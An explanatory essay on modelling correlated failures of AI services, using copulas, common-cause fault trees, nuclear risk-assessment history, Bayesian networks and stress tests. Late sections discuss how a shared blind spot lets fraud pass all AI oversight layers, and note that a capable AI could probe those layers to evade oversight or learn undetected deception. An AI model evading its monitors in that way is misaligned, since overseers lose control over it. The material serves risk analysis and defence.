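According to *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, the t copula has tail dependence at every correlation above −1, including zero. With four degrees of freedom and zero correlation, the tail-dependence coefficient λ is about 0.08.

Correlation measures whether two scores tend to move in the same direction. If the correlation is zero, a very bad score for the contract service doesn't make the refund service's score more likely to be bad than good. But it does make it more likely that W was small, in which case the refund service's score is probably extreme too, with an equal chance of being bad or good. The scores are therefore uncorrelated but not independent, because the size of one helps predict the size of the other.

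The failures themselves are positively correlated in this case. If one service fails, another fails with probability 9.5%, compared with 1% if failures were independent. An assessor who tested only the correlation between scores would miss this.

### Results for the ten services

The four rows below have the same failure probability for each service and the same expected loss of $10 million a year. Both t copulas have four degrees of freedom.

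| Copula | Chance that another given service fails, if one has | At least one failure | Five or more failures | Loss exceeded at most once in 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 9.6% | 1 year in 41 million | $200 million |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.3 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 1 year in 4,000 | $400 million |
| Student t, correlation 0 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 1 year in 1,600 | $500 million |
| Student t, correlation 0.3 | 19% | 5.7% | 1 year in 350 | $700 million |

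The probability of five or more failures is about 0.00025 with the Gaussian copula, 0.0006 with the uncorrelated t and 0.003 with the correlated t. The company meets its limit in the first case, narrowly exceeds it in the second, and is at about six times the limit in the third. The gap is wider for seven failures, which is more than the owner can pay for. They happen in about one year in 58,000 with the Gaussian copula and one in 1,400 with the t copula at the same correlation.

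This difference arises partly because a correlation of 0.3 stands for different amounts of joint failure in the two copulas, as the second column shows. If the assessor raises the Gaussian correlation to about 0.6, pairs of services fail together as often as they do under the correlated t copula, and the probability of five or more failures is then about 0.003 under both. So for this rule the two formulas nearly agree when the assessor fits them to joint failures. But joint failures are rare and leave almost no data to fit, so the assessor usually has to take a correlation from ordinary conditions and rely on the formula to extend it into the tail, and the two formulas then give different results.

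### Fitting the correlation

Even with good data, an assessor can easily enter the wrong correlation. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between hidden scores, but a record of failures shows only whether each service failed. With a hidden correlation of 0.3 and a failure probability of 1%, the correlation between recorded failures is 0.046. An assessor who entered 0.046 as ρ would put the chance of five or more failures in a year at roughly one in three million, which is almost 700 times too low.

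Statisticians convert the recorded correlation into the hidden one, which they call the tetrachoric correlation. Chen found that all 67 language models in the study failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Chen says an earlier version of the analysis skipped the conversion, which made joint failure appear 32 times as common as the copula predicted, compared with about 2.5 times after the conversion.

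The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence does not seem to fully explain the remaining gap. Chen fitted a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence, to the average pair, and it still predicted only 2.6%. The margin of error around the observed 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%, so even the low end is above that prediction. This again suggests that the gap comes from a small set of problems that every model fails.

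Under the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3, all ten services fail together in about one year in 14 million. Suppose instead that a single fault takes down all ten once in about 2,150 years, and that they otherwise fail independently. With the right background failure rate, each service and each pair fails exactly as often as under the copula. But total failure is thousands of times as likely, and the probability of five or more failures nearly doubles to 0.00047. Choosing a copula with a heavier tail isn't enough if the real danger is one specific fault.

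Fitting tail dependence directly is also difficult. In *Copula Averaging for Tail Dependence in Insurance Claims Data*, Hu and O'Hagan (2021) fitted nine copulas to 1,500 simulated pairs of insurance claims. The Gumbel copula fitted best, with an upper tail dependence of 0.20. The Gaussian copula fitted almost as well, with a tail dependence of zero, and the t copula was close behind, with 0.004. They propose averaging the copulas, with more weight on those that fit better, which gave 0.14. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on one copula, but the average still depends on which copulas the assessor includes.

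Their real data came from an Irish motor insurer with 452,266 policies. They compared claims for damage to the customer's own car with claims for damage to other people's property, and only 2,098 policies had both. They also removed a few extremely large claims that caused numerical problems. So even a large insurer with a year and a half of records had little evidence about the part of the distribution that tail dependence describes.

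### The Gaussian copula and the credit crisis

The Gaussian copula is best known for its use in credit markets. In 2000 the financial mathematician David Li proposed using a copula to model when borrowers default. Banks were pooling loans or bonds and selling the pool in slices called tranches. Investors in the safest tranche lost money only if many borrowers defaulted, much as the owner breaks the acceptance rule only if many services fail. The one-factor Gaussian copula let traders price every tranche with one correlation, and it became a market standard.

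There had been warnings in both the research and the market prices. A paper on correlation by Embrechts and colleagues, which circulated from 1999 and appeared as a book chapter in 2002, showed that outside the bell curve and its close relatives, many joint distributions can share the same separate risks and the same correlation. They also made this case to practitioners in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. Market prices also suggested the model was wrong, because traders needed different correlations for different tranches of one pool, whereas a correct model would have fitted every tranche with the same correlation.

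In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, American mortgages defaulted in large numbers and supposedly safe tranches lost much of their value. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) says that people have "demonized" the Gaussian copula as a cause of the crisis, partly because it lacks tail dependence.

The formula was partly to blame, because it makes joint extremes rare by construction and summarises a whole pool in one fixed correlation. But its inputs were also bad. Many default estimates came from years of rising house prices, when borrowers in trouble could usually sell or refinance, so a t copula with the same estimates would also have been wrong. For the ten services, keeping the Gaussian copula but raising each failure probability from 1% to 3% increases the probability of five or more failures to about 0.0027, nearly as much as switching to the t copula. Users also made poor choices of their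 own, such as treating a model price as a measured fact and buying on the basis of a credit rating alone.

### What researchers have proposed for AI

Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for cases such as correlated failures across many AI agents, but warn that choosing the right one can be difficult. The proposals published so far for AI mostly illustrate the method with invented numbers.

Perrier simulated a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Each stage could use conventional methods or AI. The AI versions were usually better on average but had a small chance of an extreme failure. Perrier linked the stages with a Gaussian copula and built a second model as a Markov chain, in which the business moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. The results are in arbitrary units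 of cost or time, at the 95% level.

| Use of AI | Value at Risk, copula | Expected shortfall, copula | Value at Risk, Markov chain | Expected shortfall, Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 50 | 91 | 130 |
| Some stages | 38 | 45 | 128 | 166 |
| All stages | 31 | 63 | 167 | 211 |

The two models differ in scale, so only their rankings are comparable. By Value at Risk, full use of AI is the safest option in the copula model but the most dangerous in the Markov chain. By expected shortfall, it is the most dangerous in both. Perrier chose the distributions and correlations for illustration, so these results aren't evidence about real AI systems, but they show that two reasonable ways of linking the same stages can lead to opposite advice. A Gaussian copula is also a questionable choice for a model meant to capture rare AI failures, because it makes extreme failures at several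 stages unlikely to coincide.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) treats AI subscriptions with a usage cap as a form of insurance. The provider collects a fixed fee and bears the cost if customers use more than expected. In one simulation with 10,000 subscribers, the expected cost is about $300,000 a week and exceeds $310,000 in only about 1% of weeks. That 1% figure assumes that subscribers' costs are independent. An update that made every task use a tenth more computing would raise the weekly cost to around $330,000.

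Gomes acknowledges this problem and lists three shocks that could hit all customers together: a decline in model quality, a malicious prompt that spreads between tools, and a model failure for which the provider has accepted liability. The paper suggests copulas as one way to model these shocks but does not fit one, and it wrongly includes the Gaussian among the copulas that create tail dependence. Its most important point is that no loss history exists from which to estimate tail dependence between AI catastrophes, so Gomes sees no alternative to borrowing data from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates.

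Data borrowed from similar risks may give a plausible range, but whether the risks are similar is itself a judgement. Customers notice a cloud outage within minutes, whereas a model that misreads one kind of contract could go on causing losses for months. An assessor could not tell from the outage record whether to use four degrees of freedom or forty.

### Causes and remedies

A copula describes how often risks are extreme together, but not why. Touzet and colleagues consider this convenient because an assessor can model dependence without assuming a cause. An owner who wants to reduce the risk, though, needs to know the cause.

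*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insurance for AI agents, separates three sources of simultaneous losses. Many customers may rely on one model provider, creating a single point of failure. An outside event, such as a court ruling that expands liability, may raise losses for companies that have no technical connection. Agents from different companies may also interact and cause harm that none would have caused alone. A backup provider would help with the first problem but not with a court ruling. In a copula with one correlation, all three would appear only as a higher correlation.

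*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a fault in a widely used model differs from a standard correlated-loss problem because it reaches every customer at once, with "no exogenous trigger and no obvious severity scale". Insurers can compare hurricanes by wind speed and path, but they have no such scale for a change that makes a model invent facts on one class of prompts. A copula can still represent the resulting losses, but it gives the insurer no way to estimate how bad the next fault might be.

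A copula doesn't show what causes a correlation, and this matters most when something changes. Suppose the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3 describes the ten services correctly, and the owner moves five of them to a second base model. If the correlation came entirely from the old base model, and the new one shares no faults with it, the two groups of five become independent, and five or more failures happen in about one year in 60,000. If the correlation came entirely from a monitor that all ten services still share, the figure stays at one year in 4,000. The copula fitted before the move is the same in both cases, so to predict the effect of the move, the owner has to find out how the services are connected.

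## How does a fault tree represent a shared cause?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back through AND and OR gates to its causes. Unlike a copula, it can include a shared cause of failures, such as a blind spot in the base model, as an event with its own probability. An owner can then remove that event, or attach it to fewer services, and recalculate the risk.

### A tree for three oversight layers

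Suppose fraudsters try to trick the refund service into sending them money, and three oversight layers check each payment before it goes out. A filter reads the customer's messages, a monitor reads the service's reasoning, and a checker compares the payment with company policy. All three run on the same base model, and each misses 1% of fraudulent payments.

The tree's top event is a fraudulent payment going out. An AND gate directly below it requires every event beneath it to happen: the service attempts the payment, and the filter, the monitor and the checker all miss it. An OR gate requires at least one of the events beneath it. Each layer's miss has an OR gate below it with two possible causes, a fault in that layer alone or a blind spot in the base model.

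The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Let F, M and K be the separate faults of the filter, the monitor and the checker, and let C be the shared blind spot. If a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and", all three layers miss the payment when

(F + C)(M + C)(K + C) = FMK + C

Multiplying out the left side gives eight terms, seven of which contain C. Since C is enough by itself, those seven reduce to C. Once the service attempts a fraudulent payment, the tree therefore has two minimal cut sets: the three separate faults together, and the blind spot alone.

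Reliability software does this automatically. According to *Common Cause Analysis*, a help page from the software company PTC, the program replaces each component's failure with an OR gate that combines its individual failure with the common-cause failures.

### The error in multiplying

If the three layers are independent, they all miss a payment with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The beta factor, β, is here the share of each layer's misses that have a common cause. If it is 0.1 and the miss rate p is 0.01, a tenth of each layer's misses come from the blind spot, so

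P(all three miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

That is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the blind spot.

| Similar layers | Fraudulent payments that pass, if independent | With a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, independent layers let one payment through every 1,000 years, while layers with the shared blind spot let through about one every year. A fourth similar layer would stop fewer than one in a thousand of the payments that get past the first three.

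Even a tiny beta factor matters when the layers are reliable. For these three, shared misses outnumber coincidental ones once the beta factor exceeds about 0.0001. An owner who wants to claim one in a million would have to show that fewer than one miss in 10,000 has a shared cause.

An analyst who calculates one gate at a time will still make the error, even with the blind spot drawn in the tree. Each layer's OR gate gives 1%, and multiplying the three results gives one in a million again, because the calculation treats the three appearances of C as separate events. The analyst has to find the minimal cut sets before putting in numbers.

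### The ten services with a common cause

The same method applies to the ten services, with years in place of payments. With a beta factor of 0.1, a shared cause takes down all ten in 0.1% of years, and each service also fails for its own reasons in about 0.9% of years. Five or more services then fail in about one year in 1,000, which is twice the owner's limit, so the company does not meet its acceptance rule. The probability of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999 × 0.991¹⁰, or 8.7%, and the expected loss is still $10 million a year.

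Almost every breach in this model costs $1 billion because, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Under the uncorrelated t copula, the probability that a second given service fails if one has is similar (9.5%, compared with 10.8% here), but the loss that the owner exceeds at most once in 2,000 years is only $500 million.

The owner would breach this rule more often if the shared cause took down five random services each time instead of all ten. The breach would then happen in one year out of 500.

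To describe how many components fail together, engineers often use the alpha factor model, which O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure. If nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k of m components failed, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

For the ten services this means estimating ten shares instead of one beta factor, and most of them concern events that have never happened.

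### The base model as its own event

A beta factor covers all shared causes without naming any of them, while an explicit event in the tree covers one named cause and the components it affects. The explicit event is better when the owner knows the cause, can estimate its probability and might act on it. The beta factor is for the remaining causes, such as several teams happening to make the same mistake. A tree can contain both, as long as the beta factor excludes the causes that have their own events.

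Nuclear engineers face a similar choice with digital control systems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the first, redundant copies of the same software may all fail for one reason, which is an ordinary common-cause failure. In the second, one digital system controls several other pieces of equipment, and they recommend modelling that dependence explicitly. A base model shared by ten different services looks more like the second problem.

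Including the shared cause as an explicit event also shows which changes would help. Suppose the company replaces the checker with a human reviewer who doesn't see the AI layers' verdicts and also misses 1% of fraudulent payments, but for unrelated reasons. The blind spot alone no longer lets a payment through, because the reviewer must miss it too. The probability that a payment gets through falls to about 0.000011, or one in 93,000, whereas adding a fourth AI layer would have barely reduced it.

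Moving some services to other base models can backfire. This can happen even if the entire beta factor comes from the original base model and the new ones share no faults with it but fail just as often.

| Services per base model | Five or more failures | Loss above $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year in 1,000 | 1 year in 1,000 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 year in 500 | 1 year in 390,000 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1 year in 17,000 | 1 year in 490,000 |

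Splitting the services into two groups of five doubles the probability of a breach, because a fault in either model is now enough to cause one. It also nearly eliminates the years that would ruin the owner, since a single fault now causes only five failures, which cost $500 million. The acceptance rule is based on the number of failures, so it doesn't reflect that improvement. Under the Gaussian copula, the same split reduced breaches to one year in 60,000, because a bad shared condition only made each service more likely to fail. The owner therefore needs to know whether a typical base-model fault stops every service that uses the model, as an outage would, or only some of them.

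A setting that can turn off all three oversight layers can matter as much as a blind spot they share. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, which they discover only when they need the part that failed. When an oversight layer stops working, the failure is often hidden, because most payments are honest and nothing seems wrong. If one setting turned off all three layers for nine hours a year without anyone noticing, about as many fraudulent payments would get through as get through because of the shared blind spot.

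### What nuclear engineers learned

The NRC published the first large risk assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the risk of accidents at US nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, directed the three-year, $3 million project. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an official, Hanauer, who had worried beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" By the NRC's account, Rasmussen and Levine improved fault-tree methods far beyond earlier efforts, but had limited data on an accident that had never happened.

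A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown why separate failure probabilities were not enough, because it damaged cables that served several safety systems. Zio (2025) uses the fire as an example of a common cause and contrasts it with a cascading failure, in which one component's failure puts more load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America. Oversight layers could also fail in a cascade, for example if a broken filter sent so many cases to a human reviewer that the reviewer began to miss some.

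Where the Reactor Safety Study had no data on dependence, it estimated the probability of joint failure from two bounds, the probability if the components were independent and the probability if they always failed together. The estimate was the geometric mean of the bounds, which is the square root of their product. For the three oversight layers, the bounds are one in a million and one in 100, so the estimate is one in 10,000. The method assumes without evidence that the true probability lies at this midpoint. Adding a fourth identical layer would also lower the estimate tenfold, but would barely lower an estimate made with a beta factor of 0.1.

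In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the methodology but listed inadequate treatment of common causes among the reasons the study might have understated the risk. Other weaknesses might have led it to overstate the risk. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the group had no reason to believe the estimate was too high or too low, but was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

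The power industry took a more favourable view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the industry's research institute, concludes that the study's figures were probably pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The reviewers still agreed on most technical issues.

An NRC report on dependent failures in the Reactor Safety Study said that it may often be better to lower the individual failure probabilities and use a different type of system than to try to make similar systems less dependent. Replacing the AI checker with a human reviewer follows the same reasoning.

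### From guesses to plant records

Engineers gradually replaced such assumptions with counts from real plants. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) traces the history. In 1988 the NRC published a framework for common-cause analysis, and in 1998 it published a database of failures from 1980 to 1995. Analysts search component records and plants' event reports, then note how many components failed, how badly each had degraded, how close together the failures came and how strong the evidence is for a shared cause.

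Two analysts review every event, a risk analyst checks the results for consistency, and outside experts do a final review. The classification still depends on engineering judgement, because two people can interpret the same report differently. The results are public, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates that include data through 2020.

These records can be used to test a figure like 0.1. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report an alpha factor of 0.0107 for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, meaning that about 1% of failure events involve both pumps. Each of those events contains two pump failures, so the equivalent beta factor is about 0.02. If the ten services had that beta factor, five or more would fail together in one year out of 5,000, and the company would pass. It would also pass with a beta factor slightly below 0.05.

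However, there is little reason to expect AI services to behave like pumps, and the figures vary a lot even within nuclear plants. Before the analysts add data on a particular component, their starting estimates for strainers are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% lower. The figures also vary by cause, and among pump failures with an environmental cause, 3.5% involve both pumps.

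As safety records improve, analysts have less data for estimating common-cause failures. The database contains 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, but the whole group failed completely in only 69 of them. Events fell from about 33 a year in the first five years to about three a year in the last four, and Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder. A more recent NRC report warns that uncertainty in common-cause models may also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for joint failure.

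### What AI developers could count

AI developers have no comparable record. According to MIRI's essay, safety engineers usually have years or decades of historical data and detailed causal models, while frontier AI companies have benchmarks. To estimate a beta factor, developers would need to agree on what counts as a failure and report how many cases each layer had a chance to catch, how many it missed, which other layers missed the same cases, and why. They would also have to decide how much of an old record still applies after the base model changes, a problem that is far less common with pumps.

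AI is easier to study in one respect, though, because a company can run 100,000 simulated frauds through all three layers in a short time. It should expect about 0.1 cases that all three miss if the layers are independent, and about 100 if the beta factor is 0.1. Even a much smaller test could expose a serious common cause, if the simulated frauds resemble real ones and every layer examines every case, including those another layer has already caught.

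The company could measure a beta factor for its payment checks because misses are frequent enough to count. It would still have to guess the beta factor for its ten services, which determines whether they meet the acceptance rule. Joint failures of the services are counted per year, and no test can produce thousands of realistic years.

### Bayesian networks

In the fault tree above, the blind spot always defeats all three layers. A Bayesian network can represent weaker dependence, such as a blind spot that makes a layer miss half of the affected payments instead of all of them. The network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes.

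Suppose 1% of fraudulent payments fall in the base model's blind spot. Each layer misses a payment in the blind spot with probability ½, independently of the other layers, and misses any other fraudulent payment with probability of about 0.5%. Each layer's overall miss rate is still 1%. All three layers miss a fraudulent payment with probability 0.01 × ½³, or about one in 800. A fourth similar layer would halve that, which is useful but far less than the hundredfold reduction it would bring if all misses were independent.

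Bayesian networks also let an assessor update probabilities when new evidence arrives. If the filter turns out to have missed a fraudulent payment, Bayes' rule gives

P(blind spot | filter missed) = (0.01 × 0.5) / 0.01 = 0.5

The probability that the monitor missed the same payment rises from 1% to about 25%. If the monitor missed it too, the blind spot is almost certainly the cause, and the probability that the checker also missed it is about 50%. An owner who finds one miss should therefore check the other layers immediately, even if their test results are good.

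The main drawback is the number of probabilities that analysts must supply. An event with ten direct causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 entries in its table. Simplifying formulas can reduce the work, but they are also assumptions about dependence. Where data are lacking, experts estimate the entries, and a carefully drawn network can make their guesses look more precise than they are.

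### Two applications to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, developed the most detailed adaptation of these methods. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and possible areas of impact. For each, they trace how harm could occur, either forwards from the system or backwards from the harm, where fault trees can help. They break a scenario into conditional steps, for example

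P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

This multiplication is valid however the steps depend on each other, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Replacing a conditional probability with one from a separate test would be a mistake.

Assessors then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands suit the poor data, but they would be too coarse for the owner's rule. The Gaussian copula's figure of one year in 4,000 passes that rule and the uncorrelated t copula's one in 1,600 fails it, but both would probably be in the same band.

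The resulting report card gives the highest risk level in each group and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that less serious scenarios would not dilute the worst one, and they object to reducing an assessment to a single figure. A maximum also avoids double counting. But if an assessor entered the ten services as ten scenarios with the same ratings, the maximum would be the same as for one service, whether or not the services failed together. Wisakanto and colleagues include interactions between a system's features, and they say the most crucial need in uncertainty research is for methods that handle correlated failures across several AI systems. They consider Bayesian networks particularly promising for overlapping risks.

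A bow-tie study from June 2026 calculated a probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. The researchers listed six threats, including deceptive AI and failed shutdown mechanisms, and gave each two or three preventive barriers. They multiplied each threat's starting probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then added the six results.

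For deceptive AI, the central values were a threat probability of 20% and three barriers that fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, which multiply to 2.7%. The six products add up to 12.4%, and a simulation that varied all the inputs gave a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The researchers inferred many of the inputs from publications that don't contain those figures.

The study treats all barriers as independent, although several appear in more than one place in the tree. "Scalable alignment techniques", for example, protect against three of the six threats. The tree has 17 positions for preventive barriers but only 11 different barriers. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as possible, only the strongest one would reduce the risk from that threat, and the central values would give a total of about 38%. The researchers acknowledge that correlated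 failures could raise the risk, but their 90% interval does not account for them.

The interval is also narrow because the simulation draws each input separately, so high and low values tend to cancel out. When the researchers varied all six threat probabilities together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. If the experts who supplied the inputs share a bias, that wider range is more informative, but it still leaves out dependence between barriers.

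Dependence matters less here than for the refund service because the barriers are weak. Complete overlap raises the bow-tie result about threefold. For three layers that each miss 1%, complete overlap would raise the probability that all three miss from one in a million to one in 100, a factor of 10,000. So the better the individual safeguards are, the more a low combined figure relies on them failing independently.

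### Can anyone list the causes in advance?

A fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that trees of separate component failures can be insufficient for AI, because a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts and an AI system can fail in new ways. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs. They propose searching systematically through a system's features, without claiming to find everything. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, lists unforeseen risks, subjective probabilities and rapid ageing among the framework's limitations.

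A beta factor partly answers this objection because it can cover shared causes that nobody has identified. But it has to be estimated from a record in which such causes could have appeared, and a record from last year's models may not contain the faults of this year's. Conceptual work such as Dung and Mai's list of conditions that defeat several alignment techniques can help identify shared events to add to the tree, but it doesn't provide their probabilities.

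An incomplete tree can still justify rejecting a system. If the known causes alone put the probability of five or more failures at one year in 1,000, the owner already exceeds the limit, and any missing causes would raise the probability further. Approving a system with the same tree is much harder, because the owner must also argue that the missing causes would add little to the probability.

Attackers create a different problem because they don't make random attempts. If one kind of fraud in a thousand passes all three layers, an attacker who tries 1,000 unrelated kinds has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If the layers were independent and only one kind in a million passed, the attacker's chance would be about 0.1%. After the first success, the attacker can repeat the method until somebody closes the gap, so the 1% miss rate doesn't apply to those later attempts.

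A capable AI system trying to avoid oversight could search in the same way, and it may have more information about the layers than an outside attacker does. Training can make this worse. MIRI's essay warns that training a model to pass deception tests may also teach it to deceive without being detected.

The tree can still represent an attacker, but with different events. Instead of a random miss, it needs the probability that someone finds a shared gap during the year and the expected damage before the company notices and fixes it. These figures depend on the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the speed of the response. An owner could reduce them by limiting repeated attempts, watching for unusual payment patterns and capping the total the refund service can pay in a day. The cap would limit the loss even if the attacker found a gap that isn't in the tree.

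## What do scenarios show that probability models miss?

In a scenario, an assessor describes a chain of events and works out the total loss across everything the events affect. Copulas and fault trees mostly model how often failures happen together. With a scenario, the assessor also traces which services stop as a result, who repairs them, which contracts apply and who pays in the end. Some of the resulting costs may not be listed under any individual risk.

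Assessors use scenarios in three ways:

- In a stress test, they assume that an event happens and work out the loss.
- In a reverse stress test, they assume that the company is ruined and look for events that could have caused it.
- In a scenario model, they attach a probability to each step, which also gives an estimate of how often the loss will occur.

Stress tests are routine in banking. A supervisor might tell every bank to assume that unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by 30%, then check whether each would still have enough capital. UK regulators have also required banks and insurers to run reverse stress tests since 2010.

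### A faulty update reaches all ten services

For the ten services, an obvious event to test is a faulty update to the base model:

1. The model's developer releases an update that makes the model ignore the last pages of long documents.
2. The company runs one set of tests for all ten services. The test documents are short, so the update passes.
3. All ten services switch to the update on the same night.
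4. The contract service leaves out final clauses, the patient service overlooks recent symptoms, and the refund service misses the spending limit at the end of its instructions. The company has to shut down all ten.
5. Each service has its usual loss of $100 million, so the total is $1 billion.

The owner can absorb $600 million, which leaves a shortfall of $400 million.

This result needs no estimate of correlation. Under the four copulas compared earlier, the loss the owner exceeds at most once in 2,000 years ranged from $200 million to $700 million. The stress-test loss is $1 billion whichever copula is right, because the assessor assumes the joint failure instead of estimating its probability. The assessor needs to know which services use the model, whether they share tests and an update date, what a failure costs and how much the owner can pay. Most of these are facts about the company,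 which are much easier to establish than the correlation between rare failures.

The owner can also change one step and repeat the calculation. Suppose the company moves only two services a week to the new version. If the fault shows up within a week, two services fail and the loss is $200 million. If nobody notices it for four weeks, eight services are running the update and the loss is $800 million. Staggering updates therefore works well against a crash but poorly against an error that goes unnoticed for a month.

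### Costs that arise only in a joint failure

So far a failure has cost $100 million whether or not other services failed too. In practice a joint failure would probably cost more per service. Suppose the company has backup staff who take over when a service fails, and that a failure would cost $150 million without them. They can cover two services at a time. The faulty update then costs

2 × $100 million + 8 × $150 million = $1.4 billion

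A copula that joins the ten original risk lines cannot produce this figure, because those lines add up to at most $1 billion. An assessor could add the higher cost to the model, but someone has to think of it first. Working through the event step by step makes that more likely.

The extra cost also changes the earlier conclusions about splitting the services between two base models, five on each. A fault in one model had seemed affordable because five failures cost $500 million. They now cost $650 million, so the fifth failure ruins the owner. In the fault-tree example, the split had cut the frequency of losses above $600 million to one year in 390,000. With backup staff for only two services, such losses would occur in about one year in 500.

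### Working backwards from ruin

In a reverse stress test, the owner starts with a loss above $600 million and asks what would be enough to cause it.

| Route to ruin | Smallest event that is enough | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fault | Seven failures at $100 million each, or five if there are too few backup staff | Which services share a model, a monitor or an update date |
| One runaway service | A single loss of more than $600 million | Spending limits, and how quickly staff can switch the service off |
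| Weaker finances | Four failures, if earlier losses have halved what the owner can absorb | How soon the owner could rebuild its reserves |
| Claims over past decisions | 60,000 customers who are each owed slightly more than $10,000 | How many old decisions could contain the same error |

The acceptance rule limits the probability of five or more failures, so it covers only the shared fault. The other three routes involve four failures, one failure and possibly none, because a service that makes the same small mistake for years may not have a "serious failure" in any of those years.

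An ordinary stress test starts with an event someone already had in mind. Starting with the loss instead makes it easier to find events nobody had considered, although the search still depends on the imagination of the people doing it.

### How much is prevention worth?

Neither kind of stress test includes a probability, so neither can show which precaution is worth paying for. Suppose two precautions each cost $2 million a year and would each prevent an $800 million loss. A stress test would show the same $800 million loss for both. But if one loss happens once in 100 years and the other once in 10,000, the first precaution saves an average of $8 million a year and the second saves $80,000.

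The owner can get part of the way by calculating a break-even probability. If staggered updates cost $2 million a year and reduce the loss from a faulty update by $800 million, they pay for themselves when

probability per year > 2 / 800 = 1 in 400

The owner then only has to judge whether a faulty update is more or less likely than that, which is easier than estimating its exact probability. With the beta factor of 0.1 from the fault tree, a shared failure happens about once in 1,000 years. Staggering would then save $800,000 a year on average, which is less than it costs. The owner might reasonably pay for staggering anyway, because it can turn a ruinous loss into an affordable one.

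### SaferAI's method

To rank many precautions or compare a risk with a limit, assessors need probabilities. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a way to estimate them for scenarios, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Assessors divide the possible harms by who acts, whom they target and what route they use, then select the most relevant combinations.
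2. Build a model of each scenario, with the steps that lead from a hazard to actual harm.
3. Estimate the risk if attackers make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each part of the model would change at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times.

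For cyberattacks, the second step has four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by a fifth, the expected damage rises to about $104 million, because the increases multiply. A company that looked only at the success rate would see a rise from 5% to 6% and miss most of the change.

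Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and used scores on two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of AI's abilities. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The estimate rose significantly again when they assumed AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. This higher estimate is probably the better guide to the risk from AI at the end of 2026. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

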